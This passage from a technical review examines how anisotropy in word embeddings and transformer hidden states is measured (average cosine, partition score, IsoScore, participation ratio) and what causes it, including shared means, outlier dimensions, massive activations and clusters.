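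The formula also gives the size of the mean needed to produce a given average cosine. An average of 0.6 requires a mean whose squared length is 1.5 times the total variance, and an average of 0.99 requires 99 times. Older word vectors had much lower average cosines. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) lists the average vector length and the length of the mean vector for several sets. For word2vec these are 2.04 and 0.69, which implies an average cosine of about 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.14 for GloVe and 0.29 for the paper's own Skip-gram vectors.

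Centred data has an average cosine near 0 when the vectors have similar lengths, but the average can be far from 0 when their lengths differ. The average cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector. Suppose nine points on a line sit at −1 and one sits at 9. Their mean is 0, but their unit vectors average −0.8, so the average cosine is 0.64. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) states that the average is 0 for any centred data, whatever its shape. This is a good rule for vectors of similar length, but it isn't true in general.

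*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the offset more directly, by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average vector length. It also reports the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. When the vectors have similar lengths, the ratio is just the square root of the average cosine, although the paper presents the two measures as complementary.

Using too few pairs rarely causes much error in the average cosine. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error from 1,000 independent pairs is at most 0.032. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found much lower average cosines than earlier papers, some of which used as few as 1,000. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, but a large gap must have another cause, such as a different choice of words or texts.

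### The partition score

The partition score comes from a theory of word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, model a text as a slowly moving vector $c$ that represents the current topic. The probability of the next word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c^\top v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector. Turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing by their sum, the partition function

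$$Z(c) = \sum_w \exp(c^\top v_w).$$

Arora and colleagues prove that if word vectors have no preferred direction, $Z(c)$ is almost the same for most topics $c$. Mu and Viswanath turned this property into a score by comparing the smallest and largest values over all unit vectors:

$$I = \frac{\min_{\lVert c\rVert=1} Z(c)}{\max_{\lVert c\rVert=1} Z(c)}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for isotropy. To connect it with the spectrum, they expand the exponential. For $n$ vectors with mean $\mu$ and second-moment matrix $M$,

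$$Z(c) = n\left(1 + \mu^\top c + \tfrac12\, c^\top M c + \dots\right).$$

The first-order term is constant over directions only if the mean is zero, and the second-order term only if $M$ has a flat spectrum. So the partition score, unlike average cosine, depends on the shape of the cloud.

Mu and Viswanath call the expansion very coarse. The first-order approximation, $(1-\lVert\mu\rVert)/(1+\lVert\mu\rVert)$, is 0.18 for word2vec and negative for GloVe, but the scores they report are 0.7 and 0.065.

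For a Gaussian cloud no expansion is needed. The average of $\exp(c^\top x)$ is then exactly $\exp(\mu^\top c + \frac12 c^\top\Sigma c)$, which gives two simple cases:

- If the covariance is isotropic, the score is $e^{-2\lVert\mu\rVert}$. It depends only on the mean.
- If the mean is zero, the score is $e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_d)/2}$. It depends on the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

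In the second case, the partition score depends on a difference rather than a ratio, so it changes with the units. A centred cloud with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001 has a partition score of about $e^{-50}$, or practically zero. Dividing every eigenvalue by 1,000 raises the score to 0.95, although the cloud's shape and its IsoScore of 0.073 stay the same.

Mu and Viswanath cannot evaluate $Z$ at every unit vector, so they use only the $d$ eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix. *SemPA* (2026) still uses this approximation for sentence vectors. The result can be far from the true score. For an isotropic Gaussian cloud with nonzero mean $\mu$, one eigenvector lies along $\mu$ and the rest are perpendicular to it. The true minimum and maximum of $Z$ lie in opposite directions along $\mu$, but the eigenvectors include only one of these directions, so the approximate score is $e^{-\lVert\mu\rVert}$,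 the square root of the true score.

### Six tests of isotropy scores

Rudman and colleagues set out six requirements for an isotropy score and tested five scores on artificial point clouds, most with 100,000 points. Besides three scores already described in this report, they tested an estimate of intrinsic dimension divided by $d$, and the share of variance in the first $k$ principal directions divided by $k/d$.

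| Requirement | Average cosine | Partition | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving the mean has no effect | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Rescaling an isotropic covariance has no effect | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 3. The score falls towards 0 as one variance grows | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 4. Rotation has no effect | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
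| 5. The score rises linearly with the number of directions used | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 6. Mixing a line with a ball gives a score that reflects the proportions | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The failures on tests 3 and 5 are the strongest evidence against average cosine, because the clouds were centred. In test 3, one of ten variances grew from 1 to 75, and in test 5, the number of dimensions the cloud filled ranged from 1 to all 25. Average cosine indicated near-perfect isotropy throughout. The partition score is only slightly better on test 5. By the Gaussian formula, it should be 0.61 when the cloud fills any number of dimensions from 1 to 24, and 1 when it fills all 25.

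Two of the verdicts are less certain. Test 2 multiplied an isotropic covariance in five dimensions by a factor $\lambda$ from 1 to 25. The paper's main text describes a zero mean, but its appendix gives a mean of 3 in every coordinate. With that mean, the formula for average cosine gives $9/(9+\lambda)$, which falls from 0.9 to 0.26 as $\lambda$ increases. With a zero mean, average cosine would stay at 0 and pass the test.

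Test 4 probably contains a programming error. Rudman and colleagues rotated a centred two-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and the partition score rose from 0.445 to 0.673 and 0.669 for the two rotated clouds. They attribute the change to the eigenvector approximation, but eigenvectors rotate with the data, so the score should stay near $e^{-0.8} = 0.449$ at every angle. Reading the eigenvector matrix by rows instead of columns would produce $e^{-0.4} = 0.670$ for both rotated clouds and the correct score for the original.

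IsoScore passes every test partly because of which tests were chosen. Test 1 requires a score to ignore the mean, but whether it should is the point in dispute. Test 6 requires a score of 0.5 when half of the points come from the line and half from the ball. This requirement doesn't follow from the definition of isotropy, and IsoScore meets it only if the line has the same total variance as the ball. Effective rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would also pass the first five tests. The tests are a good reason to prefer spectral scores to average cosine, but not to prefer IsoScore to other spectral scores.

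### Penalising cosine similarity

If average cosine mostly measures the mean, then training a model to lower it should move the mean without changing the shape of the cloud. Three groups have tested this by adding a penalty for high average cosine to the model's loss.

Rudman and Eickhoff applied the penalty to the last-layer hidden states in each training batch while fine-tuning three small language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The average activations moved towards zero, mainly in one coordinate. Reversing the sign of the penalty moved them further from zero. On a film-review task, the last-layer IsoScore\* values after training with the penalty were 0.004, 0.007 and 0.007. In 768 dimensions, these correspond to participation ratios of about 4 to 6, so the hidden states were still very anisotropic. The paper doesn't print the values without the penalty beside them, so these three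 numbers are weak evidence that the penalty left isotropy unchanged.

In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on ten African languages, with the penalty on the final layer. Average cosine fell by 0.18 to 0.69 relative to the original models, while IsoScore never rose and fell by at most 0.011. A different penalty, based on IsoScore\*, raised IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.029 and had little effect on average cosine.

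The result also holds for output embeddings. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* applied the penalty to those of the whole vocabulary, and two other isotropy measures stayed at 0.88 and 0.60 for an English–Romanian translation model. Directly penalising the decay of the singular values changed them to 1.00 and 0.02, which is close to perfect isotropy.

### When angles are what matters

Average cosine can still be useful. Suppose a program flags two documents as duplicates when their cosine exceeds 0.8. On the first example cloud, where the average cosine is 0.9, it would flag almost every unrelated pair, even though the IsoScore is 1. The offset of the mean causes these false matches, and average cosine detects it. For this purpose, the measurement should use the same vectors as the program, centred only if the program centres them.

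Meyer and Buys found a small advantage for the cosine penalty on language tasks. Among their five models with at least 4 billion parameters, its average score was higher than the isotropy penalty's in three, equal in one and lower in one. The largest gap was 0.4 percentage points, so the advantage may be noise.

However, applications that use cosine also depend on the spectrum. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. Cosine was practically unbeatable on the ten encoders with well-spread variance. On the nine where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative's rank correlation with the correct labels was 0.055 higher on average. That share of variance predicted the gap, so average cosine alone isn't enough to judge whether cosine will work well.

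### How small samples distort the spectrum

Spectral scores have a weakness of their own: they need many points. The reason is easiest to see through squared cosines. For a centred cloud whose vectors have similar lengths, the average squared cosine between two independent draws is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2} = \frac{\sum\lambda_i^2}{(\sum\lambda_i)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{PR}},$$

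where PR is the participation ratio. Squaring stops opposite directions from cancelling, so a line scores 1 and an isotropic cloud scores $1/d$.

Computing the participation ratio from the covariance of $n$ points amounts to averaging the squared cosine over all $n^2$ pairs, including the $n$ pairs that match a point with itself. Those have a cosine of 1, and they add about $1/n$ to the average:

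$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac1{\text{PR}} + \frac1n .$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the same law for neuroscience, with a third term because a recording captures only some of the neurons. That term disappears in an artificial network, where every coordinate is available.

A perfectly isotropic cloud has a true participation ratio of $d$, so estimating it from $n = d$ points gives half the true value. In 768 dimensions, 768 points give a participation ratio of 384 and an IsoScore of 0.50. Ten times as many points raise the IsoScore to 0.91, and a hundred times as many raise it to 0.99. The error is small for strongly anisotropic clouds. If the true participation ratio is 4, then 768 points give 3.98.

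Small samples can't create the very low scores reported for transformers, but they can hide differences between flatter clouds. Meyer and Buys used 5,000 tokens per language. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at that sample size even a perfectly isotropic cloud would have scored only about 0.55. Tokens from the same sentence also resemble each other, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of tokens.

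Rudman and Eickhoff demonstrated the bias with Gaussian data in 768 dimensions. Four of the variances were 10, 6, 4 and 4, and the other 764 were 1. The true IsoScore is 0.86, but samples not much larger than the dimension gave much lower values. For 700 points, the sampling law predicts about 0.44.

### Shrinkage and other corrections

Their repair is shrinkage, which mixes the unreliable covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$ of a small batch with a more stable one:

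$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S, \qquad 0<\zeta<1 .$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ comes from a separate, much larger sample (75,000 points in the simulation). IsoScore\* is the score computed from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\zeta$. The weights here follow the paper's algorithm, in which $\zeta=0$ means no shrinkage, but one passage of the paper swaps them. The estimate was much more stable with shrinkage, even for 700 points.

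How much shrinkage helps depends on $\zeta$. If the large sample has $N$ points, the error term $1/n$ becomes $(1-\zeta)^2/n + \zeta^2/N$. For 700 points this predicts an IsoScore\* of 0.54 at $\zeta=0.2$ and 0.83 at $\zeta=0.8$. The improvement comes from the large sample, so anyone who only wants to measure isotropy could use that sample alone. Shrinkage is useful during training, when the score must also depend on the current batch.

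When no large sample is available, the identity matrix is a common substitute for $\Sigma_S$. Adding a multiple of it makes the covariance invertible, but also adds equal variance in every direction, so it is a poor choice for measuring isotropy. For example, data on a line in 768 dimensions with variance 1 has a participation ratio of 1. Adding 0.1 times the identity to its covariance raises that ratio to 682.

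Chun and colleagues correct the bias without a second sample by leaving out every term in which the same point appears more than once, including the self-pairs that cause the $1/n$ error. They tested this estimator on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 dimensions, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The ordinary participation ratio rose as they added sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary ratio still showed the broad pattern across layers but was much too low and missed finer changes.

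Noise pushes the estimate in the opposite direction, raising the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) discusses this problem when each token is represented by its average over several contexts, and the leftover variation between contexts acts as noise. The paper argues that better models' representations vary more with context, so the error is largest for those models and can distort comparisons between models. It proposes splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the two sets of averages. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so it cancels on average.

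### Other choices that change the result

Researchers who centre the representations must also choose which mean to subtract. Meyer and Buys analysed each language separately, so differences between languages did not count as variance. Pooling the languages and subtracting one overall mean would add those differences to the covariance, usually along a few directions.

Weighting words by frequency affects the spectrum as well as the mean. Mu and Viswanath counted each vocabulary word once and found that a word's position along the top two principal directions depended strongly on its frequency.

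**Averaging over tokens.** *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* averages all the token vectors in a piece of code before comparing samples. Averaging $m$ independent vectors divides their variance by $m$ but keeps the mean, which raises the average cosine between samples. If token vectors had an average cosine of 0.5, the averages of groups of 20 would have an average cosine of about 0.95. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the increase would be smaller.

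Including the first token of each text can sharply lower the participation ratio. Some language models produce hidden states with single coordinates in the thousands, often at the first position. Suppose texts are 512 tokens long, the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and the data are otherwise isotropic with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions. The first tokens make up only 0.2% of the data, but including them reduces the participation ratio from 768 to 1.9. Average cosine barely changes, because very few random pairs consist of two first tokens.

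**Layer normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale each hidden state to a standard size, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. In the first-token example, the rescaling alone would bring the participation ratio back to about 766. Rescaling doesn't change the angles between vectors, but the learned factors can change both the angles and the spectrum. Comparisons between layers therefore need measurements all taken before normalisation or all taken after it. If software returns the last layer after normalisation and the earlier ones before it, a sudden change at the last layer may come from that difference. Meyer and Buys found that average cosine was high in most of Gemma's earlier layers and dropped sharply in the final one. They suggest that Gemma's extra normalisation steps may contribute to this pattern, but they did not test this.

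## What the anisotropy of transformers consists of

The anisotropy reported in transformers may be a shared mean, a few coordinates with extreme values, or clusters. Each affects average cosine and IsoScore differently. The baseline for comparing them is a cloud of points in 768 dimensions with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, which has an average cosine of 0 and an IsoScore of 1. The table gives both scores after a single change to this cloud.

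| Change to the cloud | Average cosine | IsoScore | Does subtracting the mean undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean: every point moves 27.7 units the same way | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Outlier dimension: one coordinate has variance 768 | 0 | 0.004 | No |
| Massive activation: one coordinate is 627 at one token in every 512 | 0 | 0.004 | No |
| Two clusters: half of the points move 27.7 units one way, half the opposite way | 0 | 0.004 | Only if each cluster's own mean is subtracted |

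The last three clouds have almost the same covariance spectrum, so every spectral score gives them the same value. To find out which one a model resembles, one has to look at which coordinates, tokens or groups of tokens the variance comes from. Real models combine several of these effects.

### The shared mean

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) studied how the embeddings of transformer language models shift together, and argued that subtracting the mean restores isotropy. Subtracting the mean does not change the covariance, so it cannot restore isotropy as defined by the covariance. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore argue that if doing so improves results on similarity tasks, the reason is probably something other than isotropy.

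All the points share the mean vector, but most of its length can come from one coordinate. The "narrow cone" that such hidden states form then lies along a single coordinate axis. In the GPT-2 mean vector that Rudman and colleagues measured, one coordinate is 198 and contributes about 39,000 to the squared length. The other 767 coordinates would each need a mean of about 7 to contribute as much together. XLNet, another language model from the same period, is more extreme. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that coordinate 667 of its last layer averages 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

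### Outlier dimensions

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of the average cosine of 0.885. A single coordinate contributed 88% in layer 11 of BERT and 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet. In the older word vectors word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

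A coordinate with a large constant value would raise the cosines without much changing which pairs look most similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance of the old ones in BERT's layer 11 and 3% in XLNet's last layer, so those coordinates largely determine which pairs look similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines still explained 82% with the top coordinate removed, but only 23% with the top three removed. The coordinate that supplies most of GPT-2's average cosine probably acts mainly as an offset, and the next two account for most of the differences between pairs.

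Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates and not a property of the whole space. The claim that it isn't a property of the whole space is better supported than the claim that it is an artefact of cosine. The same coordinates have disproportionately high variance, so they also lower IsoScore and the other spectral scores, which don't use cosines.

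Subtracting the mean removes the offset of an outlier dimension but leaves its variance. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates still drove the differences in cosine after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also standardised the coordinates. Cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. The last layers did about as well as the middle ones, whereas with raw cosines the agreement had dropped steeply in the last layers. Standardising doesn't guarantee a flat spectrum, because correlations between coordinates remain.

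Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outlier dimensions in BERT's weights. The normalisation at the end of each layer has a learned factor and bias for every coordinate. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two outliers, at coordinates 308 and 381. The positions seem arbitrary, since another published copy of BERT-base has its outliers at different coordinates.

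When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled these two coordinates by setting their factors and biases to zero in all twelve layers, a change to only 48 numbers, BERT's loss at predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random coordinates raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, disabling the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In the large version of GPT-2, disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six together multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by more than 300.

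### Massive activations

Some coordinates are extreme at only a handful of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and about 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

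Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. In BERT, up to 95% of tokens have abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates. Sun and colleagues found ten coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that are large across many tokens, and neither of the two massive coordinates was among them.

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token probably dominates the spectrum. Its two massive values average 2,557 and −1,507, and their squares, averaged over a text of 4,096 tokens, add about 2,150 to the total variance. Sun and colleagues' quantiles suggest that ordinary values have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives a total variance of about 650 over all 4,096 coordinates. On these rough figures, the first token accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Subtracting the mean hardly reduces this, because the massive values move the mean by only 0.7 units. Leaving out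 the first token reduces the variance much more, although the first full stop would still add about 210.

Massive values in several coordinates can form a single principal direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the affected coordinates become large together and keep nearly fixed ratios. In one LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the four largest measured magnitudes fit this pattern, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477. Values with a fixed ratio lie on one line, so they add one large eigenvalue however many coordinates they involve. The paper also found that one or two early blocks add the massive values and a few late blocks cancel them, so measurements at the last layer can miss them.

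Newer models still have massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 checkpoints from eight model families. Twenty met the 2024 definition. The largest activation was about 120 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Three of the four exceptions were Qwen3.5 models, whose activations are small throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 7,968, but this was only 574 times the median of 13.9 at that token, too low a ratio to qualify. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of their weights.

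These peaks can't be converted directly into isotropy scores, because the share of variance also depends on the size of the ordinary values and on how many tokens have the extreme value.

Massive activations also occur in image models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them in vision transformers, where they emerge in early layers, and in ResNet-18, an older type of image network, where they grow gradually from layer to layer.

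It is unclear whether models need massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the answer, and they recreated the first-token outlier inside it. The paper takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a different normalisation scheme suppressed massive activations without making the language model worse. Good predictions therefore don't require this source of anisotropy, even if common architectures reliably produce it.

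### Large variance, small effect

A coordinate's effect on the output depends on the weights that multiply it as well as on its variance. Let $w_k$ be token $k$'s unembedding vector and $h$ the normalised last hidden state. Coordinate $i$ changes the gap between the scores of tokens $k$ and $l$ by

$$(w_{k,i} - w_{l,i})\,h_i .$$

The softmax function depends only on the gaps between token scores. If the weight $w_{k,i}$ is the same for every token $k$, coordinate $i$ adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the probabilities, however much it varies. The last normalisation step can also shrink the coordinate before it reaches the unembedding matrix. A coordinate with little variance can still strongly affect the probabilities if its weights differ widely between tokens.

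Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in a late layer and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

This result seems to conflict with *BERT Busters*, where disabling two coordinates raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them in every layer at once. When they disabled outlier coordinates only in BERT's last layer, the model kept working normally, and the loss grew as they included more of the earlier layers. An outlier dimension can therefore be essential to the computation inside the network but have little direct effect on the output.

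Models can also learn to do without their outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers after fine-tuning, scores on nine test sets fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. Disabling the outliers before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average value and its variation, so the resulting damage could come from losing either. Sun and colleagues distinguished the two effects in LLaMA2-7B. Setting the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing each value with its average over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being present, but not noticeably on how they differ between texts. Their large variance in the cloud comes from the difference between a few special tokens and all the others.

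Normalisation helps to explain why the model depends on these constants. LLaMA2-7B rescales each hidden state to length 64, the square root of 4,096, before each block. At the first token, the massive values become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The input to the next block is therefore nearly the same vector regardless of the text. If the massive values were set to zero, rescaling would make the ordinary values roughly a hundred times larger, and the input would be very different. Attention also concentrates on these tokens, a pattern called attention sinks.

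### Clusters

Hidden states can also form groups. If group $j$ contains a fraction $\pi_j$ of the points and has mean $\mu_j$, the covariance matrix splits into two parts,

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \sum_j \pi_j(\mu_j-\mu)(\mu_j-\mu)^\top .$$

When representations form clusters, their covariance is the sum of the average covariance within the clusters and the covariance of the cluster means around the overall mean $\mu$. With $k$ clusters, the second part has at most $k-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, so a few round, well-separated clusters produce a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues followed by a flat stretch. Subtracting each cluster's own mean removes the second part, while subtracting the overall mean changes neither part. The effect on average cosine depends on how the clusters are arranged, since opposite clusters of equal size cancel out.

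In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the hidden states of models such as BERT. The hidden states were isotropic within these clusters and surfaces, even though the full set was strongly anisotropic.

In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) confirmed this for two of three models. They grouped the hidden states with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, then centred each group and computed the partition score. Using twenty clusters instead of subtracting one overall mean raised the score from 0.010 to 0.262 for BERT and from 0.015 to 0.603 for RoBERTa. For GPT-2 the score never rose above about $10^{-41}$.

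Rajaee and Pilehvar trace the disagreement over GPT-2 to the choice of score. Cai and colleagues had used average cosine similarity, which is near zero after centring even when clusters are stretched along a line, as GPT-2's were. This seriously weakens the original finding. The partition score sums exponentials, so a few points with extreme coordinates can push it close to zero. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, so most of each cluster may be rounder than the partition score indicates.

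k-means can also make a cloud look rounder when it has no clusters at all. Given one long ellipsoid, the algorithm cuts it across the long axis. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half at its mean leaves each half with only 36% of the original variance along that axis. A score that rises with the number of clusters is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are real.

Groups that come from known labels avoid this problem. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) applied Cai and colleagues' method to sentence embeddings of invoices, using both accounting labels and k-means clusters. After centring, the embeddings were almost perfectly isotropic with either grouping. The labels make the clusters more credible, but the objection to cosine similarity probably still applies because the method is the same.

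### What the dominant directions encode

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that they respond strongly to full stops, the first position in the input, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of different inputs was above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions.

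Mu and Viswanath found a link between anisotropy and word frequency in older word vectors, and it may extend to transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel note that Biś and colleagues' account of how transformer embeddings develop rests largely on token frequency. The effect of frequency is hard to separate from that of punctuation, because full stops and commas are among the most common tokens.

Rajaee and Pilehvar found evidence that the top directions inside individual clusters encode sentence structure. Many of these clusters consist of punctuation or of common words such as "the" and "of". The test used 200 groups of six sentences with the same structure but different meanings. The nearest neighbours of a comma or a "the" often came from a sentence with the same structure, but this became less common after Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the top directions.

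Rajaee and Pilehvar also compared how tense and meaning affect the distance between uses of a verb that has several meanings. In BERT, two uses with the same tense but different meanings were on average 14.24 apart, while two with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.87 apart. Removing the top directions of each cluster reduced these distances to 10.50 and 10.32, so uses with the same meaning became the closer pair. The same reversal occurred in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The differences are small, so even before the removal, tense affected the distances only slightly more than meaning did.

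Dominant directions can also encode topic or class, which may be the information a user wants. In the invoice embeddings, much of the anisotropy came from differences between vendors. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* finds that vendors and accounting labels vary along almost the same directions, because nearly every vendor corresponds to one label. Removing those directions would make the embeddings more isotropic but would also remove much of the information needed to assign the labels.

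## How anisotropy changes with depth and during training

The dominant directions in a transformer's hidden states are much stronger in some layers than in others, but studies disagree about which layers. In GPT-2, studies have found anisotropy to be greatest in the last layer, greatest in the middle, or about the same throughout. They disagree mostly because they use different anisotropy scores and different tokens.

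### Average cosine and IsoScore by layer

Ethayarajh ran sentences from a series of text-similarity competitions through GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences generally rose with depth in all three models. In GPT-2, it rose steeply after layer 8, to almost 1. In BERT, it was much higher in the next-to-last layer than in the last. It was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores the context. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent in mixing context into word vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

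Average cosine mostly measures the mean, so these curves don't show the spectrum getting steeper. Rudman and colleagues measured the spectrum itself with IsoScore on Wikipedia text. The score was below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, and did not decline significantly towards the later layers.

However, a level IsoScore curve can hide large changes in the variance spectrum. The participation ratio is at most $1/p_1^2$, where $p_1$ is the top direction's share of the variance. In 768 dimensions, IsoScore therefore can't exceed 0.004 when that share is 50% or 0.0003 when it is 90%, and layers with these two shares would look the same on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

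Meyer and Buys computed IsoScore and average cosine for nine newer models, and the two curves again differ. In most of the models, IsoScore improved at the final layer for at least some languages, while average cosine improved there mainly in the Gemma models.

The profile also depends on the language of the text, so one measured on English need not hold for a language with little web text, such as Wolof. Across 30 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of available web text and average cosine was −0.93 a quarter of the way through the layers and −0.95 in the last layer, so languages with less text tended to have higher cosines at both depths. The same correlations for IsoScore were −0.26 and 0.85, so by this measure those languages were clearly more anisotropic only in the last layer.

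### The middle-layer peak in decoders

In decoders, such as GPT, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, while encoders, such as BERT, use attention in both directions. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) found that anisotropy varies with depth differently in the two groups. They measured it on English Wikipedia text, in batches of at least 4,096 vectors, by subtracting the mean and computing the top direction's share of the variance, which is one divided by the stable rank.

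In the decoders tested, which included GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, anisotropy rose toward the middle layers and then fell. It changed much less with depth in the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

The three results for GPT-2 are compatible. Its mean vector can be longest relative to the spread in the last layer while its top direction is most dominant in the middle layers. Low IsoScore values are too close together to show this difference.

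In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using an entropy score. They stacked the hidden states of a single prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$ and computed the Shannon entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. These are the same non-zero eigenvalues as those of $Z^\top Z$, so the exponential of the entropy is an effective rank of the uncentred hidden states. In models that predict the next token, the entropy dropped in the middle layers and then recovered, which they call a compression valley. The entropy changed less across BERT's layers. Image transformers trained to predict the next piece of an image also had the valley, which suggests that it comes from the training objective rather than from language.

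Results for Mamba, which isn't a transformer, are less clear. Skean and colleagues report that the middle layers change strongly in both Mamba and Pythia, a family of decoders, but *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) describes Mamba's as stable compared with Pythia's.

More recent decoders show the same valley. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measured the entropy of each layer in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In both models, the entropy started high, dropped, and rose again to a peak, around layer 27 of 32 in Llama and layer 28 of 36 in Qwen.

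The layers near the valley are often the most useful for other tasks. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model. Whether compression makes the vectors more useful depends on what the valley consists of.

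### How one token produces the dip

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the compression valley to massive activations at the first token.

1. In an early layer, the feed-forward block adds an enormous vector to the first token's hidden state. In Pythia-410M this happens at layer 5, whatever the text.
2. Later layers only add to the hidden state, so the enormous vector stays in place through the middle of the network.
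3. The first token's squared length now exceeds the combined squared lengths of all the other tokens. The top direction turns towards the first token, and its share of the total approaches 1.
4. The entropy falls towards 0, even if the other tokens are as spread out as before.
5. Towards the end of the network the other tokens grow longer, while the first token stops growing or shrinks. The ratio of their lengths falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10, and the entropy recovers.

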